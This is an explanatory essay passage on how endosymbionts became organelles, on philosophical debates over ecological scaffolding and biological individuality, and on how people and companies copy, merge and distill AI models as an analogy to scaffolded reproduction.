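| Step | What changes | What controls the symbiont's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A microbe gets into a cell and survives there | The microbe, within limits set by the host's food and defenses |
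| Inheritance | Some of the host's offspring carry the microbe | The microbe divides, and the host's reproduction spreads it |
| Synchronized division | The microbe's numbers keep pace with the host's | The microbe's own restraint, the host, or both |
| Gene loss and transfer | The microbe loses genes, and some move to the host's nucleus | Increasingly the host, which supplies what is missing |
| Protein import | Host-made proteins do the work of lost genes | Largely the host's nucleus |

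### Getting in and being passed on

Microbes probably enter other cells often, but few of these encounters last. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) bypassed natural entry by injecting bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* through a hollow probe. *E. coli* multiplied fast and formed dense clumps, but the fungus built walls around them and kept growing elsewhere. The team found no *E. coli* in the fungus's spores, though their method could detect one colonized spore in a million.

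However, *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, a bacterium that naturally lives in other strains of this fungus, spread through the fungal threads without causing the fungus to form walls, and a few spores contained it.

A symbiont that does no harm can still miss out when its host divides. If each of n symbionts is equally likely to end up in either daughter cell, the chance that one daughter gets none is

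2 × (1/2)^n

If each symbiont goes at random to either daughter cell when the host divides, the chance that one daughter gets none is a half with two symbionts and about 0.2% with ten. A host with few symbionts therefore needs some way of making sure both daughters get at least one. *Paulinella chromatophora*, a photosynthetic amoeba, has only two chromatophores, the bodies that carry out photosynthesis, and passes one to its daughter cell at each division.

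### Sorting for spores that carry bacteria

Giger's team then imposed reliable inheritance from outside. The bacteria carried a green fluorescent protein, so a sorting machine could pick out the spores that contained them. In each round, the team grew fungi only from colonized spores, collected the new spores and sorted them again. They kept ten lines for seven rounds, then ran three more rounds with the three best lines and a pool of the other seven.

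| Measure | Start | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Colonized spores that germinate | 6.3% | 75% |
| Spores that are colonized | 0.01% | Up to 24.1% |
| Product of the two | 0.0006% | 14% on average |

By round 10, colonized spores germinated about as often as bacteria-free ones, although they took longer. They also contained fewer bacteria than at the start, which probably helped, because in the original pair, heavily colonized spores germinated less often.

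Most of the adaptation seems to have happened in the fungus. When the team injected the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88% of the colonized spores germinated, compared with 39% for the original pair. They found nine mutations that had become common in the fungal lines and none in the bacteria, though their sequencing could have missed large DNA rearrangements.

The sorting machine was a scaffold for the partnership because it ensured that only fungi with bacteria had descendants. It didn't make the fungus reproduce, since this strain forms spores without help from bacteria.

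When the team also removed this scaffold and stopped sorting, colonized spores of the original pair fell below one in 100,000 within a single round. Those of the evolved pair took four to five rounds to fall that far, so selection had prolonged the partnership without making it permanent.

Even a harmless symbiont would disappear under these conditions. A colonized fungus produces many bacteria-free spores, and because this strain resists natural infection, the fungi that grow from them remain bacteria-free. If one in ten spores from a colonized fungus contains bacteria, and these spores do as well as the others, only one spore in 100,000 is colonized after five rounds.

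In nature, a benefit to the host could replace the sorter. All ten lines produced rhizoxin, a toxin that protects this bacterium's natural hosts against amoebae and worms. If predators killed most bacteria-free fungi, the partnership might persist, but Giger and colleagues didn't test this.

### When the symbiont starts as an enemy

*M. rhizoxinica* was already suited to life in a fungus. In *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium* (2025), Gassler, Giger and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Ralstonia pickettii*, which mostly lives free in soil and water. Inside the fungus, the bacterium doubled every 1.7 hours, about as fast as in broth. At first, only 3% to 11% of colonized spores germinated, compared with 52% of spores from a fungus given no bacteria.

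The team kept one injected lineage going for 20 rounds. Under the microscope, 39% of spores from round 2 germinated, compared with 87% from round 20, and the later spores that germinated contained about twice as many bacteria. The fungus had also reduced its defenses. At round 10, 1,777 of its genes differed clearly in activity from those in an uninfected fungus; at round 20, 868 did.

Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift toward commensalism, in which the symbiont does no harm. Some harm remained, as the fungus took 112 minutes to double its mass instead of 98. The host had come to tolerate the bacteria, which still multiplied heavily.

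An older case went further without any sorting. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes how the biologist Kwang Jeon kept amoebae that had become infected with rod-shaped bacteria. The infected amoebae grew slowly, starved easily and sometimes died. After five years they grew normally, with as many bacteria inside them as before. Jeon then exchanged nuclei between infected and uninfected amoebae and found that the hosts had also changed and now needed the bacteria.

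The amoebae had lived without these bacteria only a few years earlier. A host can therefore adapt to a symbiont's presence until it no longer functions without it, even if the symbiont provided nothing useful at first.

### Why a symbiont would divide slowly

If symbionts divide faster than their host, they accumulate and may burst it. If they divide more slowly, later generations of hosts will have fewer and fewer, and eventually none. A lasting partnership needs the two rates to match. But a symbiont that limits its division leaves fewer descendants within the cell than one that doesn't, the same problem slow growers faced in shared patches.

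Uchiumi, Ohtsuki and Sasaki (2019), in *Evolution of self-limited cell division of symbionts*, modeled this conflict. In their model the symbionts' traits determine how fast they divide, and the hosts' traits determine how fast symbionts die, for example through digestion. An earlier version, in Uchiumi's thesis, *Theoretical study of evolutionary emergence and maintenance of mutualistic symbiosis* (2017), has these rules:

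1. Hosts and symbionts can live apart, but each survives better together.
2. A host can hold at most two symbionts. When it divides, they go to its daughters at random.
3. Further division by the symbionts bursts the host and releases them, and they can then infect other hosts.

A symbiont that divides quickly gives up being passed on to the host's daughters for a chance to infect new hosts. Whether this is the better strategy depends on how many uninfected hosts there are. If a burst releases three symbionts and nine in ten find a new host, it leads to 2.7 new infections on average. If only one in ten does, it leads to 0.3, and staying in the old host is better.

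Symbionts evolved restraint only when the partnership greatly benefited both sides. Souza, Solowiej-Wedderburn and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling endosymbioses*, explain why the host's benefit matters. If symbionts make their hosts much better off, infected hosts displace uninfected ones, leaving few new hosts to infect. The symbionts' success then depends on the hosts they already have.

In the model by Uchiumi and colleagues, either symbionts evolve to reproduce more slowly and hosts pass them on, or symbionts keep bursting hosts and hosts evolve to digest them faster. Under some conditions both outcomes are stable, and which one evolves depends on the starting point. A temporary shortage of uninfected hosts might therefore lead to a lasting partnership, much as small patches led particles to coordinate in the model by Doulcier's team, although Uchiumi and colleagues don't claim that a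 shortage would do this. Their model also assumes the benefits of the partnership, so it can't explain where they came from.

### How hosts control division

Restraint can also come from the host. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled parasite of insects, has exactly one bacterial symbiont, which divides just before its host does. Sørensen and colleagues report that three host-made proteins gather where the symbiont splits in two. One resembles proteins that help divide mitochondria and plastids. Maurya, Cadena and colleagues found that another of the three helps bring this protein to the division site (*Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, 2025). Drugs that stop the host's cell cycle also disrupt the symbiont's division, according to *Endosymbiosis in trypanosomatid protozoa*.

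Simulations suggest that host control works well but is not the only way to coordinate division. In *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis*, hosts and symbionts each had an evolving network of genes that controlled cell division. In the most successful run, products of the host's genes also began to act inside the symbiont, so both followed the same schedule, but other runs evolved different forms of coordination.

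### Losing genes and importing proteins

A symbiont receives many substances that a free-living bacterium has to make. Mutations that disable the unneeded genes do little harm, so these genes disappear over time. *Nardonella*, a symbiont of weevils, has only about 200 genes for proteins. Its main remaining function is to make tyrosine, which weevils need for their hard outer covering, and even for this the weevil supplies the enzyme for the last step.

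Some of the lost genes are for reproduction itself. Whittle and colleagues (2021) note in *Insect host control of obligate intracellular symbiont density* that some insect symbionts lack genes for starting to copy their own DNA.

A symbiont that needs only nutrients from its host should in theory survive outside it if a biologist supplied them. Nutrients are no longer enough once the symbiont relies on proteins that the host makes. Most biologists treat the import of such proteins as the boundary between symbiont and organelle.

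Protein import is hard to evolve because the machinery bacteria use to send proteins out can't simply run in reverse. Most proteins bound for mitochondria carry a tag at the front end, the part the cell makes first. Receptors on the mitochondrion recognize the tag, and the protein passes through channels in the mitochondrion's two membranes. Once a symbiont can import a protein made by the host, it can lose its own gene for that protein.

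The known cases are at very different stages:

| Symbiont or organelle | Estimated age of the partnership | Remaining genome | Host-made proteins found in or on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Over 1.5 billion years | Genes for at most 66 proteins | Hundreds |
| *Paulinella* chromatophore | 90–140 million years | Genes for about 870 proteins | Hundreds |
| Nitrogen-fixing organelle of a marine alga | About 91 million years | 1.4 million DNA letters | More than 350 |
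| *Angomonas* symbiont | 40–120 million years | 0.8 million DNA letters | Seven |
| Spheroid body of the diatom *Epithemia* | 12–35 million years | 2.5–3 million DNA letters | Six |

The *Angomonas* symbiont has a smaller genome than the alga's organelle but far fewer known host proteins, so a symbiont can lose many genes while importing few proteins. The spheroid bodies, which also fix nitrogen, pass reliably from parent to offspring, although it is unclear whether any of the six proteins crosses their outer membranes. Reliable inheritance therefore doesn't need large-scale import. Both counts of host proteins may be too low, because the methods miss rare ones.

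*Paulinella* is useful because it acquired photosynthesis separately from plants and much more recently. Its chromatophores have lost about two thirds of their original genes. Roughly 60 genes moved from the chromatophore to the nucleus, which gained another 170 from other bacteria, but most of the proteins that the chromatophore imports come from the host's own genes. These imported proteins include enzymes that copy, unwind and join DNA. The host has therefore gained control over DNA replication, which the chromatophore must complete before it can divide.

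### The nitrogen-fixing organelle

The newest member of this group lives in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. It turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use, and the alga supplies it with carbon compounds. Biologists had long called it UCYN-A and regarded it as a symbiont. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (Coale et al., 2024) showed that it divides in step with the alga's other organelles and imports proteins that the alga makes. The paper called it an early-stage organelle, or "nitroplast".

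The evidence for import came from comparing proteins in whole algal cells with those in isolated UCYN-A. According to ASM's *Beyond Endosymbiosis*, more than 350 proteins encoded by the alga were more abundant in UCYN-A than in the whole cells. Of these proteins, some fill gaps in chemical pathways where UCYN-A has lost genes, and about 62% carry a distinctive extension at the back end that is presumably a tag for import. Mitochondrial tags are usually at the front, so the two import systems probably evolved independently.

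Sørensen's review found no evidence that any UCYN-A genes had moved to the alga's nucleus. Such gene transfer is common when a symbiont becomes an organelle, but it is apparently unnecessary if the host has suitable genes of its own.

The nitroplast's new status as an organelle has held up so far. Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, count it as the fourth case in which a bacterium became an organelle and gave its host a new function. The direct evidence comes from one lineage, UCYN-A2. Biologists have proposed up to eight, according to *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A*, and the others may be less integrated.

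The alga and its nitroplast reproduce as a unit, but only the alga seems able to live without the other. It can still lose its nitroplast in the laboratory if the water contains other usable nitrogen, while the nitroplast relies on the alga for hundreds of proteins.

### Dependence that doesn't reverse

Gene loss is one reason partners can't easily separate. Uchiumi and Sasaki (2020), in *Evolution of division of labour in mutualistic symbiosis*, found another in a model of two species that both need the same two substances. Each species divides its effort between making the two substances, and its output of each is the square of the effort it puts in, so specialists are more productive. Partners share their output equally. An individual's success is the amount of one substance multiplied by the amount of the other.

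A generalist splits its effort evenly and makes 1/4 of each substance. Its success is 1/16, whether it lives alone or with another generalist. Two specialists that make different substances have 1/2 of each to use, so their success is 1/4. A specialist alone has a success of zero.

Specialization always evolved when the chance of finding a partner was above two thirds. Below that, generalists could also persist, but specialists did not become generalists again. If a specialist puts 1% of its effort into the other substance, it loses about 2% of its success with a partner, while its success without one rises only from zero to about 0.0001. Small steps back to independence therefore bring no net benefit. In a variant where even slight effort produces a useful amount, specialists could revert if partners became very scarce.

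These species have to find their partners again in each generation. A symbiont that the host reliably passes on runs little risk of ending up without a host, so dependence should evolve even more easily.

The symbiont doesn't always become the more dependent partner. In the natural partnership between the fungus *Rhizopus* and the bacterium *M. rhizoxinica*, the host's reproduction came to rely on the symbiont, at least in the dark. Biologists can grow the two separately, but according to Giger and colleagues the fungus can't form spores without the bacteria. *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts* has since reported that light can make the fungus form spores without them.

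### Mutual benefit or capture

Biologists disagree about how the partnership that led to mitochondria began. On one view, both cells benefited from the start. Each used substances that the other released, and the neighboring cells came into closer contact until one was inside the other. On another, one cell exploited the other. Either the host engulfed the bacterium as prey and failed to digest it, or the bacterium invaded the host as a parasite. *Genesis of ectosymbiotic features based on commensalistic syntrophy* treats all three origins as possible.

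Mutual benefit would explain why neither partner destroyed the other before inheritance became reliable. It also fits the finding by Uchiumi and colleagues that restraint evolves only if both sides gain a lot. Those who think the partnership began as exploitation can reply that parasites can already enter cells, survive there and evade defenses. Jeon's amoebae and Gassler's fungus show that a harmful infection can become tolerable or even necessary within years.

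Immediate benefits may also be rare. Souza and colleagues describe a study that randomly paired computer models of bacterial metabolism, simulating one bacterium living inside the other. More than half of the pairs could grow, but very few grew faster than their ancestors had alone.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Uchiumi's model requires large benefits when restraint evolves, which may be long after the bacterium enters its host. A bacterium could have arrived as prey or parasite and become useful later. The benefit can also change with conditions. Carrying green algae helps or harms the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* depending on the amount of light.

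Cells now depend on mitochondria, but that doesn't show whether the first hosts benefited from them, because Jeon's amoebae came to need bacteria that had first made them ill. Karnkowska and colleagues say that even the order of events and the partners' identities remain under debate. It is also unclear what would count as a gain for the bacterium, since its descendants are in nearly every animal and plant cell but none can live or multiply without a host.

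### How far the patch models fit

For symbionts, as for pathogens, hosts are in many respects literally patches. A few symbionts start the population in each new host, and host generations are often longer than symbiont generations (*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*), just as collective generations are longer than particle generations.

The patch models fit endosymbiosis less well where they treat patches as passive. The food in a patch is replenished by the model's rules, whereas hosts reproduce, and a useful symbiont leads to more of them. Hosts can also evolve, while in the patch models only the particles can. In Giger's experiment, the host fungus did most of the adapting. The red and blue cells that evolved the developmental corrector are a closer match in one respect, because selection acted on a combination of two lineages, but neither color lived inside the other or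 passed it on to offspring.

The comparison is only an analogy when it comes to internalization. Mats in the pond would become independent of the reeds by evolving their own way of staying apart and sending out founders. In endosymbiosis, the host becomes part of the new individual instead of being replaced.

Whether reproduction has become internal therefore depends on whether the unit is the cell or the mitochondrion. A cell with mitochondria contains the machinery that copies and distributes them, so reproduction is internal to the cell. But much of that machinery lies outside the mitochondrion, in the nucleus and the surrounding cell. A mitochondrion can't start a new lineage in a dish of nutrients, though its free-living ancestor could divide wherever it found food.

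## How much the surroundings explain and how much the parts must supply

A mat needs a reed to hold it up and glue made by its cells, so an account of how mats began to reproduce can start from the surroundings or from the cells. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished these two kinds of explanation in 1996. An internalist explains something by changes in the thing or its parts, and an externalist explains it by changes in its surroundings. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat and colleagues give the example of 100 cells that form a ball. An internalist would look for a developmental mechanism in the cells, while an externalist might look for a round container that forced them into that shape.

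Both sides accept that cells and surroundings matter, but they disagree about which change starts a transition. In snowflake yeast, a mutation has to keep cells together before clusters can have any advantage. In the patch model, the patches come first and mutations for slow growth follow.

The pond is less clear-cut because a mat needs sticky cells to form and a reed to stay afloat. The reeds count as the starting point only if sticky mutants keep arising regardless, as they do in Rainey's vials.

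### Fitness transfer

Most explanations of transitions have been internalist. In one influential account, the biologist Richard Michod proposed that cells transfer their fitness to the group as they specialize. A cell's fitness depends on survival and reproduction, and a specialized cell can give up one of them. In the alga *Volvox carteri*, for example, some cells keep the colony alive but never reproduce.

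Suppose a cell's fitness is its score for survival multiplied by its score for reproduction. A generalist that scores 0.4 on each has a fitness of 0.16, while a specialist that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other has a fitness of zero. Now suppose cells live in pairs, and a pair's scores are the averages of its members' scores. A pair of generalists still has a fitness of 0.16, but a pair of opposite specialists scores 0.5 on each, so its fitness is 0.25. Specialization therefore raises the pair's fitness even though it reduces each cell's own fitness to zero.

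The word "transfer" is misleading because the zero is an estimate of how a specialist would do alone, while the 0.25 applies to a pair.

The calculation also assigns the pair its own fitness, so it applies only once pairs can reproduce as pairs. Bourrat and colleagues complain that internalist explanations tend to take such group-level properties for granted, although they cite Michod's work as an exception.

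Internalists can reply that cheats can destroy a group, so the main problem is how cells came to cooperate. Bourrat and colleagues agree that a group must control its cheats before it can do without a scaffold. But cells can cooperate without their group ever producing another group, so the two sides are largely answering different questions.

Internal and external explanations sometimes describe the same fact in different ways. Cells in one patch are close relatives because a single cell founded the patch. A biologist who studies kin selection, which favors traits that help relatives, would say that slow growth spreads because the cells are related. An externalist would point to the patches and the dispersal that made the cells related. Watson, Levin and Buckley note in *Design for an Individual* (2022) that kin selection predicts how much cooperation to expect from a given pattern of interactions,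 but doesn't explain how the pattern arose.

Bourrat and colleagues concede that a change of perspective is not a testable hypothesis. Its value is in the experiments it suggests. Someone who looks only for internal causes may keep the environment constant and so never find out what a different one would have done.

### What "scaffold" adds to "cause"

Every organism depends on its environment, so "scaffold" could easily become another word for "cause". One critic complained that the term covers "pretty much any interactive phenomena above physics and inorganic chemistry". Neto, Meynell and Jones (2023), in *Scaffolds and Scaffolding*, quote this complaint and try to narrow the word's meaning.

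The term "scaffolding" was used in developmental psychology before it was used in evolutionary biology. For example, a child who is afraid to cross a street can do so with an adult, whose presence is calming. Over many crossings, the child learns to read the signs and watch the traffic, and eventually no longer needs the adult. If the adult had stopped helping after the first few crossings, the child might never have learned.

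They define a scaffold as a set of outside conditions that makes an otherwise unlikely change more probable by interacting continuously with whatever is changing, which gains new abilities as a result.

Neto and Meynell (2022), in *Scaffold*, emphasize that a scaffold sustains a change, whereas a trigger only starts one. They also point out that a scaffold's parts have to fit together. In the patch model, for example, separate patches and single founders favor slow growth only if dispersal comes late.

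Veit's definition is stricter in that it requires the scaffold to eventually disappear or become part of the system, and the property it supported to become internal. Neto and colleagues object that this excludes the patches in Black and colleagues' model, where nothing had yet become internal. They also find the definition too broad, because it seems to include a snowball that breaks a bottle and then melts.

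The first objection matters more for research. Under Veit's definition, a biologist watching the pond couldn't tell whether the reeds were a scaffold until the mats had stopped needing them. It is simpler to call the reeds a scaffold now and treat internalization as a separate step that may never happen.

Neto and colleagues also suggest that biologists could infer past scaffolds from the traits they helped produce. Egyptian obelisks weigh hundreds of tons, so archaeologists infer that the builders used scaffolds, although nobody has seen one. Similarly, a trait that seems very unlikely to evolve in a single well-mixed population could be evidence of a past scaffold. But the strength of this inference depends on how well biologists can rule out other ways the trait could have evolved, and there is at least one other known way for group reproduction to evolve.

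### Reusing what cells already have

In snowflake yeast, the cells supply everything that selection among groups needs. Clusters remain distinct because their cells stay attached to each other. Cell death lets branches break off and start new clusters, which resemble the old ones because their cells are related.

The surroundings still explain why the clusters spread. In the laboratory, experimenters favored yeast that settled quickly, and clusters settle faster than single cells. But this selection didn't give clusters their way of reproducing.

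Clarke describes an even simpler beginning in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*. In a freely mixing population, a mutation makes one cell slightly sticky, so it and its descendants sometimes form clumps. Cells in a clump partly share a fate, which creates weak selection among clumps. A second mutation that makes clumps sturdier can then spread and strengthen that selection. The explanation isn't circular, because the first mutation arose by chance and didn't depend on selection among clumps.

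Stickiness alone may do little to advance this process. If clumps form from whatever cells meet, and later fall apart into single cells, a new clump will have little in common with any earlier one. The yeast avoids this problem because its clusters grow as related cells stay attached, and they break into smaller clusters rather than single cells. How much a simple mutation achieves therefore depends on how the cells already divide and die.

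### Letting the particles arrange themselves

Watson and colleagues accept that scaffolding avoids the circularity, but object that it relies on fortunate outside conditions. Neto and Meynell similarly worry that scaffolds may be rare historical accidents, because a natural scaffold needs several parts to coincide for a long time and nothing may connect those parts. Rarity doesn't refute the hypothesis, because transitions are rare too, but it makes the hypothesis less useful as a general explanation.

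Watson and colleagues also point out that cells might evolve to escape the structure, for example by dispersing more. The patch model rules this out by assuming that cells can't leave early or move into a neighbor's patch. In Bourrat's grid model, fast growers escaped, and slow growth evolved only when he prevented movement.

An alternative to ecological scaffolding is social niche construction, the evolution of traits that change which individuals interact. The size of a founding group is one such trait. If some cells disperse in smaller groups, the populations they found will be more uniform, and cooperative cells in those populations will mostly help other cooperators. Small founding groups and cooperation could then spread together, even if the environment didn't happen to provide patches of the right size.

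Watson and colleagues say that this works in some circumstances, but the test of heritable stickiness in Nitschke's model was inconclusive.

Watson and colleagues then propose "evolutionary connectionism", which applies ideas about learning in neural networks to evolution. A neural network learns by changing how strongly its simple units affect one another, and some networks do this without a teacher or central control. Selection on particles could similarly change the relationships between them until they act as a whole, before any selection among groups has taken place.

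They hypothesize that a new individual requires relationships whose result is more than the separate contributions of the parts. For example, suppose a pair of cells can feed only if one is type A and the other is type B. No score for each type on its own could predict which pairs thrive, because either type may thrive or starve depending on its partner. In Williams's herds, by contrast, knowing each deer's speed is enough to predict the outcome.

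Neural networks need more than one layer of connections to learn a rule like the one for mixed pairs. Watson and colleagues therefore compare transitions to deep learning, which uses many layers, and hypothesize that the same conditions may make both possible.

Working together also doesn't ensure that A and B reproduce together. An AB pair still needs a way to produce more AB pairs, which is the problem the red and blue cells faced in their droplets.

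### Cells that build their own patches

Bourrat and colleagues offer another way to rely less on luck. In their sketch, cells feed on a patch of food and leave waste at its edge. The waste builds up until the cells can no longer move away freely. The loose gathering of cells becomes a patch with a boundary, and selection can start to act on patches. Later, the cells might evolve traits that let them use a second kind of food, which no cell could use on its own.

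The boundary is a by-product of feeding, so it doesn't have to evolve for the purpose of separating groups. Once it exists, it acts like any other scaffold. But waste around a patch explains only how groups become separate. Some cells must still get out and reach fresh food, and a barrier that traps them makes this harder. Bourrat and colleagues leave formal models of the idea to future work.

They also point out that the line between inside and outside can move during a transition. According to one disputed hypothesis, shells began as a way for animals to get rid of excess calcium and only later protected them. The matrix that holds an animal's cells together is outside each cell but inside the animal. If the waste barrier became part of a group in this way, the group would have internalized its boundary even though no cell contained it.

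### When the transition is complete

Clarke thinks an individual needs two kinds of mechanism. Policing mechanisms limit selection among its parts, as a single-cell bottleneck does by making the parts nearly identical. Demarcation mechanisms make selection between whole units possible, as a cell wall does by preventing mixing. A human muscle cell has many policing mechanisms but isn't an individual, because it has lost the capacity to take part in selection.

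In 2013 Clarke left open the possibility that outside mechanisms could suffice early in a transition, if they were stable enough for their effects to be heritable. By 2016 she had decided that individuality must be intrinsic, meaning it depends only on the unit itself. Otherwise, she argued, it would depend on unrelated facts about the environment, population size and luck.

Unwin Holzapfel (2024) defends the earlier suggestion in *Biological Individuality Is Not Necessarily an Intrinsic Property*. He cites experiments on mats of *Pseudomonas* by Brockhurst and colleagues, who repeatedly discarded 99.9% of the cells and moved the rest to fresh broth. Cooperators were most common when the transfers came at intermediate intervals. If transfers were too frequent, the mats never became dense enough for cooperation to help, and if they were too rare, cheats took over. Unwin Holzapfel regards the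 mass deaths as policing from outside, because they leave few survivors and so reduce variation within the mat.

He distinguishes this from cases where the surroundings only support a mechanism that the organism already has. Gut microbes, for example, help regulate an animal's immune system, but the immune system is part of the animal. In the mats, he argues, the deaths themselves are the policing mechanism.

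The experiment is good evidence that outside events can protect cooperation, but weaker evidence for individuality. In a vial with a billion cells, a million would survive each transfer, so variation would fall much less than with a single founder. The experimenters also transferred the cells themselves, so the mats did not have to reproduce on their own.

Bourrat requires internal mechanisms and some resilience. In a later paper, Bourrat and colleagues add that a new individual has evolved only if something prevents the cells from returning to independent life once the scaffold is gone. This condition could give the wrong answer. If the cells had lost the ability to live alone, removing the reeds might kill them. The condition would then be met, because the cells had not returned to independent life, even though the mats had not reproduced.

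In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) question the sharp division between a reproducing system and its surroundings. They think such systems tend to join with parts of their environment. An offspring begins as a sample of its parent's material, and it also inherits the ability to use outside support. The offspring can carry less with it if its surroundings reliably provide more.

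Griesemer and Shavit suggest that a function once performed by a scaffold can move into a whole community rather than into any one member, and that a community has to provide such support reliably. Their example is a Neolithic village of hunters, gatherers, farmers and shamans. Nobody in the village knows every role, so one migrant couldn't found another like it. The founders might have to include people from each occupation who already know how to work together. Griesemer and Shavit call their framework a first rough sketch.

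The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose mats have lived on the reeds of one pond for thousands of generations, and nine in ten leave at least one daughter mat. In a pond without reeds, a mat sinks and leaves none. In one version of the case, waves knock loose the cells that found new mats. In the other, the mats have evolved a way to release swimming founders. Applied to this case, the views seem to imply the following:

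| View | Waves detach the founders | Mats release the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke in 2013 | Perhaps an individual, if reeds and waves are stable enough | More clearly an individual |
| Clarke in 2016 | Not an individual in either pond | Perhaps an individual in both, since the mechanism is in the mat |
| Unwin Holzapfel | Perhaps an individual, but only among reeds | The same, if the reeds still provide policing or demarcation |
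| Bourrat | Only Darwinian-like | Partly Darwinian, with little resilience |
| Griesemer and Shavit | Mats and reeds form a joined system | The same, but founders carry more of what they need |

Needing a particular habitat doesn't by itself disqualify the mats, because every organism needs one. A dandelion relies on soil to grow in and wind to carry its seeds, but it makes the seeds. Mats that release their own founders are similar, while mats that need waves to detach founders rely on their surroundings for part of reproduction itself.

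A biologist could find out what the reeds contribute by replacing their functions one at a time. If the mats reproduce as well on stones or wooden posts as on reeds, they need only something to hold on to. If new mats keep resembling their parents when the supports stand close together, the cells must have their own way of keeping groups apart. If founders continue to leave in calm water, the mats no longer need waves to release them.

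## People and companies as the machinery that copies AI models

A mat needs a reed to hold on to and perhaps a wave to carry its founders away, but its cells divide and mutate by themselves. An AI model normally depends on people and companies to copy it, change it, choose which versions to use and withdraw the others.

### What passes from one model to another

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A language model may have billions of weights, but together they form a large file that a person can copy without understanding how the model works.

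To use the model, a company loads the file into the memory of its computers. Each running copy is an instance. Many instances can run at once and have different conversations. A conversation doesn't normally change the weights, so what happens in it is not passed on to later instances. Some products save notes about their users, but store them separately from the weights.

Starting more instances of a model is a bit like growing apple trees from cuttings. Godfrey-Smith describes apple trees around the world that all derive from one tree in Iowa and are parts of the same clone. More instances make a model more common, but they all have the same weights, so selection has no inherited differences between them to act on. Downloading a model's weights can have a larger effect, because the new owner can alter them and release the result. The downloaded file is like a propagule, even though it starts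 out identical to the original.

Developers have several ways of making a new model from an old one:

| Method | What the developer does | What the new model gets from the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on a smaller set of examples | All its weights, which then change |
| Quantization | Rounds the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | All its weights, less precisely |
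| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging | A share of its weights |
| Distillation | Trains another model to imitate its outputs | Behavior, but no weights |
| Training afresh | Starts again from random weights | Perhaps its design, code or training data |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights. By that definition, a distilled model has no parent, although it may behave much like the model it imitates.

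### Who does the work of the scaffold

Most parts of the patch model have a counterpart in the AI industry:

| Function | In the patch model | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping units separate | Gaps between patches | Developers store models as separate files and sell them as separate products |
| Producing variation | Mutations in the cells | Developers fine-tune, merge and retrain |
| Making some more successful | The number of living cells at dispersal | Users and developers choose what to run and what to build on |
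| Removing units | Cells left behind die | Companies withdraw old models |
| Starting new units | Wind or tide carries founders | People copy files to new hardware and release new versions |
| Passing on traits | A founding cell divides | Computers copy the weights |

Death has the least exact counterpart in AI. When a company withdraws a model, it frees computer chips for a successor, much as a collapsing mat frees a reed. But the company may keep the file, and it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so an old model can have new descendants long after its withdrawal. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares stored models to a bank of dormant seeds. In every run of his six-generation experiment with a population of language models, merging a model with its own stored ancestor gave better results than merging it with a contemporary.

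Biologists and philosophers disagree about how to describe the way people select AI models. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They argue that when anyone can download and change a model, so many users, hobbyists and competitors affect its success that the process is more like ecology than breeding. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that crop varieties and dog breeds also came from thousands of people with different aims, who often selected without meaning to.

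Boudry is right that people still make the choices, but nobody has to intend the overall result. If developers tend to build on whichever model is already popular, an early release may have many descendants even when a later one is better. Whether or not anyone intends the result, the copying happens outside the model, just as the patches reproduced through wind and tide, which had no aims.

### Mixed, planned and interrupted descent

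AI models often have more than one parent. A *Pseudomonas* mat on a reed grows from a single cell, but a merged model has at least two parents, which can be of different kinds. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose recorded parents include an image model from Google and a language model from the Qwen family.

Sexual reproduction also mixes lineages, so mixing doesn't rule out natural selection. Its effect on selection depends on how much of each parent survives. Suppose one model answers one kind of question correctly 80% of the time and another never does. A child that learns from an equal mixture of their answers will be right about 40% of the time. If developers then mix that child with a third model that lacks the ability, the figure falls to about 20%. Critics of Darwin raised the same problem in the nineteenth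 century, when many biologists thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. Gilestro found that this kind of averaging cancels the benefit of having several parents. When he merged specialized language models so that each kept its strongest contribution, the merged model did better than every parent.

Distillation loses information even when there is only one parent. In Gilestro's simplest model of distillation, the child learns from a random sample of the parent's outputs. If the parent shows some behavior once in 10,000 answers, a child trained on 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of getting no example of it. Once the behavior is lost, later generations can't recover it from that line. When a few cells of two types found a new group, the same kind of sampling error makes the group's mix of types differ from its parent's.

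Fresh data from outside the lineage can make up for the loss. Let diversity be the probability that two random outputs are different, and suppose each generation learns from m real examples and a much larger number of its parent's outputs. Diversity then settles at this fraction of its level in the real data:

2m/(2m + 1)

One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however many outputs come from the parent. Trained networks depart somewhat from the formula, but real data helped in every case Gilestro tested. An image generator trained only on its own outputs went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of the data was real. So the surroundings both copy what a distilled lineage inherits and help to maintain it.

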